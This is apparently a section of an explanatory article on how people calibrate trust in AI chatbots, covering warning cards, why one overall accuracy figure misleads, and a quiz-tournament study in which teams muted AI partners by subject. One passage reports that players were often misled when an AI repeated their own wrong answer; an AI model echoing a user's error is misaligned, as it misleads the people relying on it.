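The cards significantly reduced people's preference for a chatbot over a web search for medical questions and for help with managing a condition, but not for emotional companionship, where people preferred the chatbot with or without the cards. The warnings may therefore have made people more selective, but we can't tell from the study whether they chose well, because nobody had to accept or reject an answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured neither overreliance nor underreliance. The drop in trust was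 an improvement only if people had trusted chatbots too much before.

### What one figure can mean for an assistant

The 76% accuracy figure in the first puzzle study did not match either model's measured accuracy, although people saw only one model at a time. Cohen and colleagues derived it from DCNet, which had solved 87.9% of a large set of test puzzles, and Claude, which had solved 10 of 16, or 62.5%. The average of those two rates is closer to 75%. With only 16 puzzles, Claude's true accuracy could have been anywhere from about 39% to 82%.

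When an assistant answers questions on any subject, its measured accuracy depends on the mix of questions in the test, even if the test is large. Suppose it is right on 95% of trivia questions and 60% of questions about medicines. Someone who asks nine trivia questions for every one about medicines will get right answers 91.5% of the time, while someone who asks one trivia question for every four about medicines will get them 67% of the time. Showing both people the same overall accuracy figure would mislead at least one of them.

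Accuracy figures are also harder to interpret for longer answers. If an answer makes ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being true, the whole answer is correct only about 60% of the time. Such an assistant could correctly be described as either 95% or 60% accurate, so readers need to know whether the developers counted claims or answers.

People can learn to expect different accuracy from an AI in different subjects. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed 23 experienced quiz players in tournaments where each team chose two AI partners from a pool of 16. The AIs' accuracy on the tournament questions ranged from 30% to 80%, and their strengths differed by subject. On some questions, an AI could answer without permission and risk losing points unless its team had muted it. Teams muted AIs up to 30% more on subjects where AIs did badly, such as music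 and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams earned more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs active, capturing 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. The ninth team muted its AIs too often.

The players had to learn this from results, because the AIs' confidence scores helped little. When a player and an AI disagreed, using the AI's stated confidence to choose between their answers was right about as often as chance. Players could also be misled by an AI that agreed with them. When one AI repeated their wrong answer and the other gave the right one, they failed to switch 64.5% of the time. These players were skilled and saw the AIs succeed and fail during play, whereas someone asking a chatbot for medical advice usually doesn't see how often it is right.

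Developers could replace the overall accuracy figure with one for each kind of question, and state the model version, the number of test cases and what counted as correct. In an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, people corrected more errors after reading where an AI did badly, which suggests that such detail can help. But separate figures work only if users can recognise which kind of question they are asking, and only for questions with an agreed answer. When someone asks a chatbot for company or for advice on leaving a job, there may be no right answer to measure its accuracy against.
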